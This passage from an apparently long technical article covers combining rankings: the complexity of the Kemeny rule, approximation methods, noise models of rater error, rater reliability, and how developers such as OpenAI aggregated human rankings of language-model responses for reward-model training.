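Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the three-rater result independently of Peters in the same month, also starting from MAX CUT. The paper also shows that deciding whether a particular item comes first in some Kemeny ranking is at least as hard, so a developer who needs only the winner does not have an easier problem in the worst case. Checking whether a given ranking is optimal is hard too. Its total is quick to add up, but there may be no quick way to show that no other ranking has a lower total.

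Madarasi also found exactly how much agreement makes the problem easy. If more than two-thirds of the raters agree on every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and sorting the items by majority gives the Kemeny ranking. This is because each rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle. With eleven raters, those majorities can therefore total at most 22 votes, which is the total in the running example (7 + 9 + 6). If at least eight raters had agreed on each pair, a cycle would have needed at least 24. Madarasi also proved that, for any fixed number of raters from three upwards, the problem is hard if the guaranteed agreement is two-thirds or less.

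### What hardness means in practice

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, and the proofs rely on very large sets of items. In Peters's construction, M is 1000(n + 1)⁴ for a network of n points. With ten points, the three raters would have to rank more than 878 million items.

The difficulty of computing a Kemeny ranking matters little for the responses to a single prompt. Four responses have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Checking all 36 pairs in each order of nine responses takes about 13 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. Twenty responses have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking a billion a second would take 77 years. A program can avoid trying them all because the best order for a given set of responses at the top of the list does not depend on the order of those below. It can therefore find the best order for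 each set by building on the results for smaller sets, and twenty responses have only about a million subsets.

Longer lists, such as leaderboards of a hundred models, usually call for integer programming. For each pair, a variable c(x, y) equals 1 if x comes before y and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the number of disagreements with the raters, subject to two kinds of constraint:

c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1

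c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1

The first kind of constraint makes the program choose one order for each pair, and the second rules out cycles. For 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 constraints against cycles. Phung and Hamel (2025) report in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* that general-purpose solvers become slow and unpredictable at about this size if they have to work from the constraints alone.

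Phung and Hamel speed up the search by first settling the order of as many pairs as possible. In the eleven-rater example, suppose a ranking puts C above B. If the two are neighbours, swapping them lowers the total by 7. If A is between them, moving C to the end lowers the total by 7 for the pair B and C and raises it by 1 for the pair C and A, so it still falls by 6. No optimal ranking can therefore put C above B. A similar argument shows that A must come above B, since changing B, C, A to A, B, C lowers the total by 3 for one pair and raises it by 1 for another. Together these results give the ranking A, B, C without a search. For longer lists, the method checks whether a pair's margin is large enough to outweigh the effect of any items that might lie between the two, and uses each settled pair to help settle the rest.

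Phung and Hamel tested the method on 2,400 artificial profiles of 100 items with 5 to 20 raters, using a laptop and allowing five minutes of solving time per profile. It solved all but four, each of which had only five raters with almost random rankings. It also solved all but four of the complete, tie-free profiles in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data. Each unsolved PrefLib profile contained a group of more than 200 items that the preliminary steps could not divide.

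The difficulty of computing the ranking depends as much on how far the raters agree as on the length of the list. In one test with 500 items and ten raters, each rater had a 57% chance of putting neighbouring items in the right order. The method settled 99.8% of pairs in about half a second, and the largest group left to solve had 11 items on average. When the chance fell to 51%, the method settled 95% of pairs, but the largest remaining group had 496 items because the unsettled pairs linked almost the whole list together.

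### Approximate answers

When an exact search takes too long, a developer can use a faster rule that guarantees a total no more than a certain multiple of the best. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list several:

| Fast method | Guaranteed total | Total in the eleven-rater example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise total differences in position (Spearman's footrule) | At most 2 times the best | 12 |
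| Copeland, with ties broken arbitrarily | At most 4 times the best | 12 to 21 |
| Order by pairwise votes lost, which is equivalent to Borda | At most 5 times the best | 15 |

The footrule adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. This sum is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance, so the ranking with the lowest footrule total has a Kemeny total at most twice the lowest possible. Of these faster methods, only Copeland guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first, and in experiments its rankings tended to have lower Kemeny totals than those based on votes lost. Other methods can get as close as desired to the lowest Kemeny total in time bounded by a power of the list's length, but they are too slow to use.

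A ranking can have a total close to the minimum and still be far from the best ranking. In the example, the ranking B, C, A has a total only 17% above the minimum, but it puts the Kemeny winner last. A developer who wants only the top response should therefore be wary of these guarantees.

The 2026 paper also deals with fixed constraints, such as requiring one item to come before another whatever the raters think. The intended use is laboratory data, but a developer could use the same approach to keep a harmful response below a safe one. If C had to come above A in the example, the best remaining ranking would be B, C, A, which puts B first even though the constraint does not mention it. Phung and Hamel extend Copeland's method to such problems and keep its factor of 4, but this version may violate some of the constraints. Other methods in the paper always satisfy them, with factors of 4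 and 8.

### Ties and missing comparisons

More than one Kemeny ranking can be optimal. Madarasi notes that with two raters, every order that respects the pairs they agree on is optimal. If two raters rank four responses in opposite orders, all 24 possible orders tie. Phung and Hamel give an example with four raters and eight items in which eight rankings share the lowest total, 35. One item can be anywhere from first to fourth in these rankings, because the raters split 2–2 between it and each of three others. An odd number of raters prevents even splits, but rankings can still tie. The six items in Peters's construction have two optimal rankings, one with A first and one with D first. If a program returns only one optimal ranking, its users can't see that others tie with it, and which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as input order.

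The margin form of the rule also works when raters skip pairs or call two responses equal, since they then add nothing to the margin for that pair. But if different numbers of people judge different pairs, the developer has to choose between measuring margins in votes and in percentages. Suppose all eleven raters compare A with B and B with C, but only three compare C with A, and all three prefer C. In votes, the margins are 3 for A over B, 7 for B over C and 3 for C over A, so the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A tie. As percentages of those who voted on each pair, the margins are 27%, 64% and 100%, and B, C, A wins. With all the votes, the result was A, B, C. Vote counts give little weight to pairs that few people judged, while percentages treat three unanimous raters as stronger evidence than a 9–2 vote.

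### Squared distances

When more than half of the raters submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns it, whatever the others think. This makes sense if the raters are trying to find one correct order, and under a simple model of rater error the Kemeny ranking is the most probable one. It is less attractive if the minority has different values. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) revives a second rule from Kemeny's original work, which squares each distance before adding them up. One large disagreement then counts for more than several small ones, and the result behaves more like an average than a median.

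In the eleven-rater example, both rules choose A, B, C. Now suppose the two raters with the ranking C, A, B switch to A, B, C, so that seven raters hold that ranking and four hold B, C, A:

| Possible result | Distance to A, B, C (7 raters) | Distance to B, C, A (4 raters) | Total distance | Total squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
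| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 14 | 28 |

The other three rankings do worse on both measures. Kemeny adopts the majority's ranking unchanged, while the squared rule chooses the ranking halfway between those of the two groups. The groups disagree on two pairs, A against B and A against C. The majority has about 64% of the raters, and that share of two pairs is about 1.27, which rounds to one. Under the squared rule, the majority therefore gets its way on one pair and the minority on the other. The majority would need more than three-quarters of the raters to get both.

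Lederer and colleagues proved that this proportional split holds for any two rankings. In their example, a website ranks six hotels, weighting price at 70% and review scores at 30%. The price and review rankings disagree on ten pairs of hotels. The squared rule agrees with price on seven of these pairs and with reviews on three, while Kemeny agrees with price on all ten. They also showed that the squared rule is the only rule that satisfies the conditions of Young and Levenglick's theorem when this proportional property replaces the Condorcet property and a mild continuity condition is added.

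With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. For six items, the squared rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17% of raters hold. For long lists, this cannot happen if more than 25% of raters hold the ranking. Kemeny can return the reverse of a ranking that almost half the raters hold. The squared rule is also NP-hard to compute, and Peters notes that his result extends to it for three raters. However, Lederer and colleagues could compute it reasonably quickly for up to 80 items.

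Proportional influence over a ranking is most useful when the whole ranking matters, as it does for a list of hotels. If the developer needs only one response, the squared rule chooses B in the split example, which is the first choice of four raters, even though the other seven rank A first and B second.

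## When can disagreement among raters be treated as error?

Kemeny's rule can also be justified without axioms. If, as Condorcet assumed, the responses have one true order and the raters judge it imperfectly, then the Kemeny ranking is the order most likely to be true, under simple assumptions about the raters' mistakes.

A noise model makes those assumptions exact by specifying how likely each ranking is, given the true order or true scores. The choice of model matters because, in the eleven-rater example, the best response is A under some reasonable noise models and B under others.

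### Condorcet's model

Assume that every possible order is equally likely before anyone votes. Each rater then compares each pair of responses and picks the truly better one with probability p, which is above one half and the same for all raters and all pairs. No judgment influences any other. Grossi gives a short proof that the likeliest order is then the Kemeny ranking. With three responses and eleven raters, it runs as follows:

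1. Three responses form three pairs. If a rater disagrees with the true order on d pairs, they agree on 3 − d, so the probability of their ranking is p^(3−d) × (1−p)^d.
2. That equals p³ × φ^d, where φ = (1−p)/p.
3. The raters judge independently, so their probabilities multiply. The probability of all eleven rankings is p³³ × φ^D, where D is the total Kendall tau distance between the true order and the raters' rankings.
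4. Since p is above one half, φ is below 1, and φ^D is largest when D is smallest. The order with the smallest D is the Kemeny ranking.

The developer only needs to know that p exceeds one half, not its exact value. In the example, D is 12 for the order A, B, C and 14 for the runner-up, B, C, A. If p is 0.6, the votes are 2.25 times as probable under the first order as under the second.

One of the assumptions cannot hold exactly. A rater who judged each pair separately would sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and could not then write down a ranking. At p = 0.6 this would happen to 24% of raters. The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, avoids the problem by discarding any cyclic set of judgments and drawing again. The probability of a ranking at distance d from the true order becomes

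P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three responses, Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. It is the same whatever the true order is, so the Kemeny ranking is still the likeliest. At p = 0.6, 28% of raters would submit the exact true order and 8% its reverse. They would order neighbouring responses correctly 60% of the time, and the first and last 66% of the time.

### The likeliest order and the likeliest best response

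A developer who needs only one response should ask which response is most likely to be the best, and the answer can differ from the top of the likeliest order. A is the best response if the true order is A, B, C or A, C, B, so the developer has to add the probabilities of those two orders. Leaving out factors that all orders share, the sums are:

- A is best: φ¹² + φ¹⁹
- B is best: φ¹⁴ + φ¹⁵
- C is best: φ¹⁸ + φ²¹

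The exponents are the total distances. Dividing by the total over all six orders gives probabilities (rounded, so some sums are off by 0.1):

| Possible truth | Total distance | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 12 | 52.3% | 23.2% |
| A, C, B | 19 | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| A is best | | 55.3% | 36.4% |
| B, C, A | 14 | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| B, A, C | 15 | 15.5% | 18.2% |
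| B is best | | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| C, A, B | 18 | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| C, B, A | 21 | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| C is best | | 5.9% | 25.6% |

At p = 0.6, A is the response most likely to be best. At p = 0.52, it is B, the Borda winner, even though A, B, C is still the most likely order. The change happens at about p = 0.54. When raters are fairly accurate, one order is much more likely than the others, so its first response is probably the best. When they are close to guessing, the orders have similar probabilities, and the two that start with B are together more likely than the two that start with A.

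It is hard to tell from the votes which case applies. Of the raters' 33 pairwise judgments, 21 (64%) agree with the order A, B, C. That figure overstates the raters' accuracy, because Kemeny's rule selects the order that agrees with the most judgments.

A Condorcet winner may not be the response most likely to be best. Condorcet thought it always was, but Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. In the earlier variant of the example where A is the Condorcet winner, six raters rank the responses A, B, C and five rank them B, C, A. At p = 0.6, B has a 52% chance of being the best and A has only a 47% chance. All eleven raters prefer B to C, so C is almost certainly worse than B, which leaves three plausible orders. B comes first in two of them, and only a 6–5 vote supports ranking A above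 B.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) prove in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* that when p is close enough to one half, the response most likely to be best is always a Borda winner. This is because φ^D is then roughly 1 − (1 − φ)D, so comparing the sums above amounts to comparing total distances, which are 31 for A (12 + 19), 29 for B and 39 for C. The two orders that start with A rank B and C in opposite ways, so the votes on that pair cancel. This leaves only the votes on pairs that include A, and the number of those votes that A wins is its Borda score.

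For eleven raters and three responses, the proof covers only accuracies within about three billionths of a percentage point of 50%. The example and the simulations show that Borda can also be right at accuracies much further from 50%. In the simulations with ten raters, ten options and p = 0.55, Borda found the best option much more often than Kemeny, Copeland or plurality, and almost as often as the exact calculation. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller, because most of the rules did well.

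In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) base the choice between these two targets on which mistakes matter. If all errors in the order are equally bad, the developer should use Kemeny. If the only mistake that matters is failing to pick the best response, the developer should use the sums. They also study a version of Condorcet's model in which one response in each pair is truly better, but these pairwise comparisons need not form a consistent order. The best choice is then easy to compute because each pair can be handled separately, whereas the exact calculation under the Mallows model is NP-hard.

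For the eleven raters at p = 0.6, the cycle is the most likely truth under that version, with a probability of 44%, compared with 29% for the order A, B, C. The votes therefore don't establish that a true order exists, which Condorcet's model assumes.

### Close calls and obvious ones

The Mallows model uses only the order of the responses, not how far apart they are in quality. If p is 0.6, raters put any two neighbouring responses in the right order 60% of the time, whether the two are nearly identical or one is plainly wrong. Two other families of models give each response a score, and raters make more mistakes on pairs with close scores.

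In the Plackett–Luce model, each response has a positive strength, and a rater builds a ranking from the top. The chance that a response comes first is its share of the total strength. The rater then removes it and picks the next in the same way. With strengths a, b and c,

P(A, B, C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c).

With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with each strength equal to e raised to the response's score.

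In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different mechanism, in which each rater perceives a response's quality as its true score plus a random error and ranks the responses by perceived quality. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√2)), where s is the true score and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail of high values, gives exactly the Plackett–Luce model.

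Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the eleven rankings gives B a strength of 0.42, A 0.34 and C 0.24, so the fitted order is B, A, C. The Mallows model gave A, B, C from the same votes. Both calculations are correct. B has only two last places, against four for A and five for C, and in the Plackett–Luce model a response's estimated strength benefits each time a rater picks it ahead of the responses that remain. But the fit is poor, because it implies that about 55% of raters prefer B to A, when only four of the eleven do.

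A developer could use whichever model predicts held-out votes better, if there are enough votes to tell. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, also describe methods for pairwise comparisons that assume much less about how scores turn into choices. These methods do considerably better when the score-based assumptions are wrong and only slightly worse when those assumptions are right.

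All of these models imply that, with enough raters, the majority on every pair will favour the truly better response and cycles will disappear. On this view, the cycle among the eleven raters is an accident of a small sample. Its persistence among a thousand similar raters would be strong evidence against these models.

### Which rules can claim to find the truth?

Condorcet started with a noise model and looked for the best rule. Conitzer and Sandholm reversed the problem and asked which familiar rules give the best estimate of the truth under some noise model. They required the votes to be independent and identically distributed, given the truth. Without those restrictions the question is pointless, because every rule is optimal under some noise model.

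| Rule | Estimates the best response | Estimates the whole order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality, Borda and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatedly eliminating the response with fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Copeland | No | No |
| Maximin (judge each response by its worst pairwise result) | No | No |
| Bucklin (count first places, then top-two places, and so on until one has a majority) | No | No |
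| Ranked pairs (accept majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would create a cycle) | No | No |

The negative results depend on the fact that if two groups' votes each make the same outcome the most likely, their combined votes must too, because the probabilities multiply. A rule that violates reinforcement, by choosing the same outcome for both groups but a different one for their combined votes, therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator.

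Conitzer and Sandholm apply this test to the elimination rule with two groups of 13 voters. In each group, A survives the first round and then wins. In the merged group, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first. Kemeny also fails this test when used to estimate only the best response, as the earlier 27-rater example shows.

The positive results show what a developer has to believe to use a rule this way. For Borda with three responses, Conitzer and Sandholm's model assumes that a rater puts the truly best response first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Each extra Borda point doubles the odds that a response is the best, so if B scores 13, A scores 12 and C scores 8, B is twice as likely as A to be the best and 32 times as likely as C. For plurality, the corresponding probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so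 the order below first place gives no information about which response is best. A developer who doubts this has a reason not to use plurality.

Copeland's failure does not rule the method out if the aim is a compromise. It is also not safe to assume that raters judge independently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier work found raters as a group tend to favour long responses. If a hundred raters share that bias, their votes contain much less information than a hundred independent judgments, and adding more raters of the same kind will not remove the bias.

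### Raters of unequal skill

In the models so far, every rater is equally accurate. If a developer knew each rater's accuracy, Condorcet's argument would need only one change. Each disagreement with a rater on a pair would count as ln(p/(1−p)) instead of 1, where p is the probability that the rater orders a pair correctly. This gives more weight to better raters. The weight is 0.41 for a rater who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. In the example, if the four raters who ranked the options B, C, A were right 70% of the time and everyone else 60%, the most likely order would be B, C, A.

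Developers rarely know these accuracies, but they can estimate them from the votes. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's. It then estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they match those answers, recalculates the answers giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

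Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues introduced in 2013, applies the idea to pairwise comparisons. Each rater k has a reliability η between 0 and 1, and

P(k prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A),

where the probabilities on the right come from a Bradley–Terry model. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, and one half gives a coin toss. A value near 0 means that the rater usually reverses the right answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the method then counts their votes for the opposite side.

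Treating disagreement as error works well when the questions have right answers, most raters do better than chance, their mistakes are independent, and each rater judges many items that others also judge. If a rater is right 60% of the time and judges 20 comparisons, the estimate of their accuracy has a standard error of 11 percentage points, even if the developer knows all the right answers. The eleven raters each judged three pairs, which is far too few to estimate each rater's accuracy.

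When raters want different things, the method can treat a minority as incompetent. Suppose eleven raters compare two responses to each of 100 prompts. On 50 prompts, one response contains an obvious mistake and every rater rejects it. On the other 50, both responses are correct but one is longer. Eight raters always prefer the shorter response and three always prefer the longer one. The method estimates that the eight are always right and the three are right half the time, which is no better than guessing. It therefore gives the three a weight of zero, even though they spotted every mistake and applied a consistent preference to everything else. If the developer had collected only the 50 prompts about length, the method would estimate that the three are never right and count their votes as further evidence for the shorter responses.

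The same risk arises with real data. In Jha's comparison of expert and crowd raters, all the experts sometimes chose one response while all the crowd raters chose the other. A reliability model fitted to everyone's votes could resolve those items by giving one pool less weight, but nobody could tell from the votes whether that was the right pool to discount. Estimating a separate reliability for each type of task would help account for differences in skill, since a rater may be good at checking code and poor at checking medicine, but the developer still would not know whether three people who like detail are wrong.

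Some raters may also act in bad faith. In *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, Liu and Moitra (2021) warn that a single outlying vote can badly distort a maximum likelihood estimate. They assume that honest rankings come from one Mallows model, and that an adversary sees all the rankings before replacing up to 10% of them with any others. Their algorithm approximately recovers the true order, and the error due to the adversary does not grow with the number of items.

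The number of raters needed for the guarantee grows roughly with (number of items / corrupted share)². For three responses and 5% corruption, that is 3,600 raters before constants and logarithmic factors. Under the guarantee, honest raters with unusual preferences also count the same as dishonest ones, since neither group fits the model.

### What raters of model responses disagree about

Whether any of this applies to language models depends on why raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets for which they had each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref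 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

Those rates don't show that the disagreement is genuine, because error alone could produce rates as high. Four raters who each picked the better response 80% of the time would all agree on only 41% of pairs. The reasons for the disagreements are more informative. The researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset to develop a list of causes, and three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each to check that they could apply it consistently. An example could have several causes:

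| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table makes that plausible. When one rater wants a short answer about gold and silver necklaces and another wants a list of considerations, neither preference is incorrect. But the researchers inferred the causes from the examples and did not ask the annotators. The researchers agreed moderately with each other, with Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A disagreement about length can still be noise if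 the same rater would choose differently a week later.

Asking people the same question twice would help to separate error from real differences in preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their earlier choices. If each person has a fixed preference and departs from it only through independent slips, they follow it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If everyone had the same preference and the same rate of slips, two different people would also agree 68% of the time. So if two people agree noticeably less often than each repeats their own choices, random slips cannot explain all of their disagreement. The rest could still come from a lasting misjudgment, such as a false belief about the subject, but more votes of the same kind would not average it away.

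*Hidden Consensus* lets raters accept more than one response instead of choosing a winner. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts, many of them about politics, religion or language. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. *Hidden Consensus* argues that training on a single winner discards responses that a majority supports.

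That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. Their written reasons are better evidence that they were not choosing at random. For example, on whether a private company should use Malay, one accepted response gave practical workplace advice, and another explained the tension between national identity and business habits. The study also measured acceptance rather than ranking. Two people can accept the same two responses and agree on which is better, so the result does not show that they would have ranked them differently.

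These studies make it unsafe to treat all disagreement over model responses as error. That assumption is most reasonable when a response contains a checkable mistake, and least reasonable when raters differ over length, format or taste, which account for more of the disagreements in both datasets. The assumption also affects the trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. Where raters agreed, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. Where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. They detected divided opinion better with a reward model that learns from every annotator's judgment and predicts a spread of scores for each response.

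### Choosing a rule without assuming a true order

If there is no true order, a developer cannot choose the rule most likely to find it. Berker and colleagues suggest instead choosing the rule whose result would change least with a different group of raters. They take the idea partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels assess the same papers, and the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers. Many people took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary.

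A developer usually has only one group of raters, so their method, Aggregation by Consistency, divides it:

1. Assign each rater at random to one of two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately.
3. Measure the Kendall tau distance between the two results, adding half a point for any pair that either result leaves tied.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and keep the rule with the lowest average distance.

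The penalty for ties matters because without it, a rule that always declared a complete tie would be perfectly consistent. A rule that always returned A, B, C regardless of the votes would also be perfectly consistent, so the developer should first limit the choice to rules that treat all responses equally.

Berker and colleagues prove that the method has several desirable properties. If every rater's ranking is reversed, it picks the reversed scoring rule, for example replacing plurality with a rule that counts last places. If only first places carry information and the rest of each ranking is shuffled evenly, it picks plurality, given enough copies of the votes. A method that picked the rule that satisfied raters most would lack this second property, because every scoring rule gives the same order on the full set of shuffled votes and so satisfies the raters equally. Splitting the raters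 shows that the other rules react to random differences in the lower places.

The method also keeps certain familiar properties that all the candidate rules share, such as always electing a Condorcet winner, but it can lose others. Raising a response in some rankings can make the method switch to a rule that places that response lower. The method may also pick the same rule for each of two groups of raters but a different rule for both groups together. The researchers show that any method that treats raters alike and passes the reversal test must have the first fault, and any that also passes the shuffling test must have the second.

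Finding the most consistent rule can be hard. Even for one fixed split, deciding whether any scoring rule gives both halves the same order is NP-complete. But a developer with a short list of rules that are quick to compute can try each one. Berker and colleagues found that ten random splits were usually enough.

The first test of the method used artificial data with a known true order, in which 100 raters each ranked 10 of 100 items. When the rankings came from a Mallows model, Kemeny was the most consistent rule and came closest to the true order. When they came from a Plackett–Luce model, fitting that model was best on both measures. So when a true order exists, looking for consistency can lead developers to the right rule even if they don't know the noise model.

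The best rule varied across real datasets. Reviewers of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope each ranked ten of more than 1,600 projects. Borda and the Plackett–Luce model were about equally consistent on these rankings, and Kemeny was clearly worse, though the program had to stop its search for each Kemeny ranking after 15 minutes. In a separate set of review scores for telescope time, the two halves disagreed on about 36% of pairs when proposals were ranked by mean score, 41% when ranked by highest score, and 44% when ranked by lowest score. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical results on both halves, but it was not always the same rule.

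With a small panel, the method may not determine which rule is best. For the eleven raters, suppose the candidates are plurality, Borda and a rule that ranks responses by fewest last places. Over all possible splits, plurality and the last-place rule tie exactly, with an average disagreement of 1.50 out of three pairs, and Borda has 1.54. Two random orders would also differ on 1.5 pairs on average. The tied rules produce different winners, A under plurality and B under the last-place rule.

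Berker and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes the votes as given, although raters might vote differently if they knew how the developer would choose the rule. A more basic limit is that consistency measures neither accuracy nor fairness. Raters who share a bias towards long responses will produce consistent results that favour them.

A rule can give stable results and still be unfair. Suppose 750 raters rank the options A, B, C and 250 rank them B, C, A. Kemeny returns A, B, C for both halves of almost any split of the raters. The squared Kemeny rule switches from a compromise, B, A, C, to the majority's ranking when the majority's share passes three-quarters, which is exactly its share here. Unless a split divides the two groups in exactly the same proportions, the squared rule will return A, B, C for one half and B, A, C for the other. Aggregation by Consistency would therefore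 choose Kemeny, and the 250 would lose on both pairs where they disagree with the majority, however often the developer repeated the vote.

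## How do language-model developers collect and combine rankings of several responses?

The methods so far all combine several people's rankings of the same responses. But when OpenAI collected rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, most sets of responses had only one rater. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process, which is the best-known case of a developer collecting rankings.

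### One labeler, several responses

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses. Each contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses and first judged each response alone, rating its quality from 1 to 7 and answering questions such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the responses. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

The team used rankings to collect comparisons faster. Earlier projects had shown labelers two responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The team split each ranking into all its pairs, dropped the ties, and trained the reward model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score.

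Dropping ties can exaggerate a preference. Suppose 100 labelers compare responses A and B, and 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 call them equal. Without the ties, A gets 80% of the votes. If each tie counted as half a vote for each response, A would get 65%.

At first the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. It fitted the training examples but did worse on new ones. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine responses the model adjusted to the same text eight times. The pairs also repeat information, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. The team stopped the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one step and averaging their losses. The model then had to process each response only once. Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise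 a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it usually didn't have multiple rankings of the same responses to combine. When two labelers did judge the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. In the training data, such disagreements mostly appear across different prompts. If one labeler prefers a short answer to one question and another prefers a long answer to a similar question, training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit both choices as well as possible.

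Developers can also remove disagreement before collecting rankings, through their choice of labelers. OpenAI chose its labelers partly by how often they ranked responses as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A test like this can exclude people with unusual preferences as well as careless people. It may have made little difference, because a separate group of labelers who had not taken the test agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that training on the average labeler's preference may be wrong when people disagree, such as when a text mainly affects a minority group.

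### What is known about current practice

Less is known about how developers collect preferences today. According to the November 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. The mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is also unknown.

The most common format is a comparison on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which response won. Meta used the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2 but stopped doing so for Llama 3, because the benefit had shrunk. Other developers start from a separate score for each response. UltraFeedback's developers, who built a dataset of AI judgments, paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower one, which uses one of the six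 possible pairs when there are four responses. Starling's developers, who built an early family of open chat models, trained their reward model on whole rankings instead of pairs. None of these variations has become standard, and the book lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal.

### Two ways to train on a ranking

Training adjusts the scores to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, and let a, b and c be their strengths, each equal to e raised to the response's score. InstructGPT's method splits the ranking into three pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry model to each:

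Loss from pairs = −⅓ × [ln(a/(a + b)) + ln(a/(a + c)) + ln(b/(b + c))]

The alternative is to use the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking:

Loss from whole ranking = −[ln(a/(a + b + c)) + ln(b/(b + c))]

Both include the choice of B over C, but the first counts A's top place as two separate wins, while the second counts it as a single win over B and C together.

A's wins over the other two responses are not independent. If the three responses are equally good, A has a one-half chance of beating each of the others. If those results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time, but it comes first a third of the time. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids the problem by splitting rankings so that no item appears in more than one pair. Such pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, though they may not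 be with real raters, and a ranking of four responses gives two comparisons instead of six. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proposes getting several independent comparisons of A and B by putting several copies of each into one ranking, but warns that a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, examine whether InstructGPT's method still works despite this dependence. They assume that raters give complete rankings, that these follow the Plackett–Luce model, and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both InstructGPT's method and the whole-ranking method approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has the smaller random error. For smaller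 samples, their guarantee for this method gets worse as K, the number of responses in each ranking, grows, but they think this comes from a loose proof.

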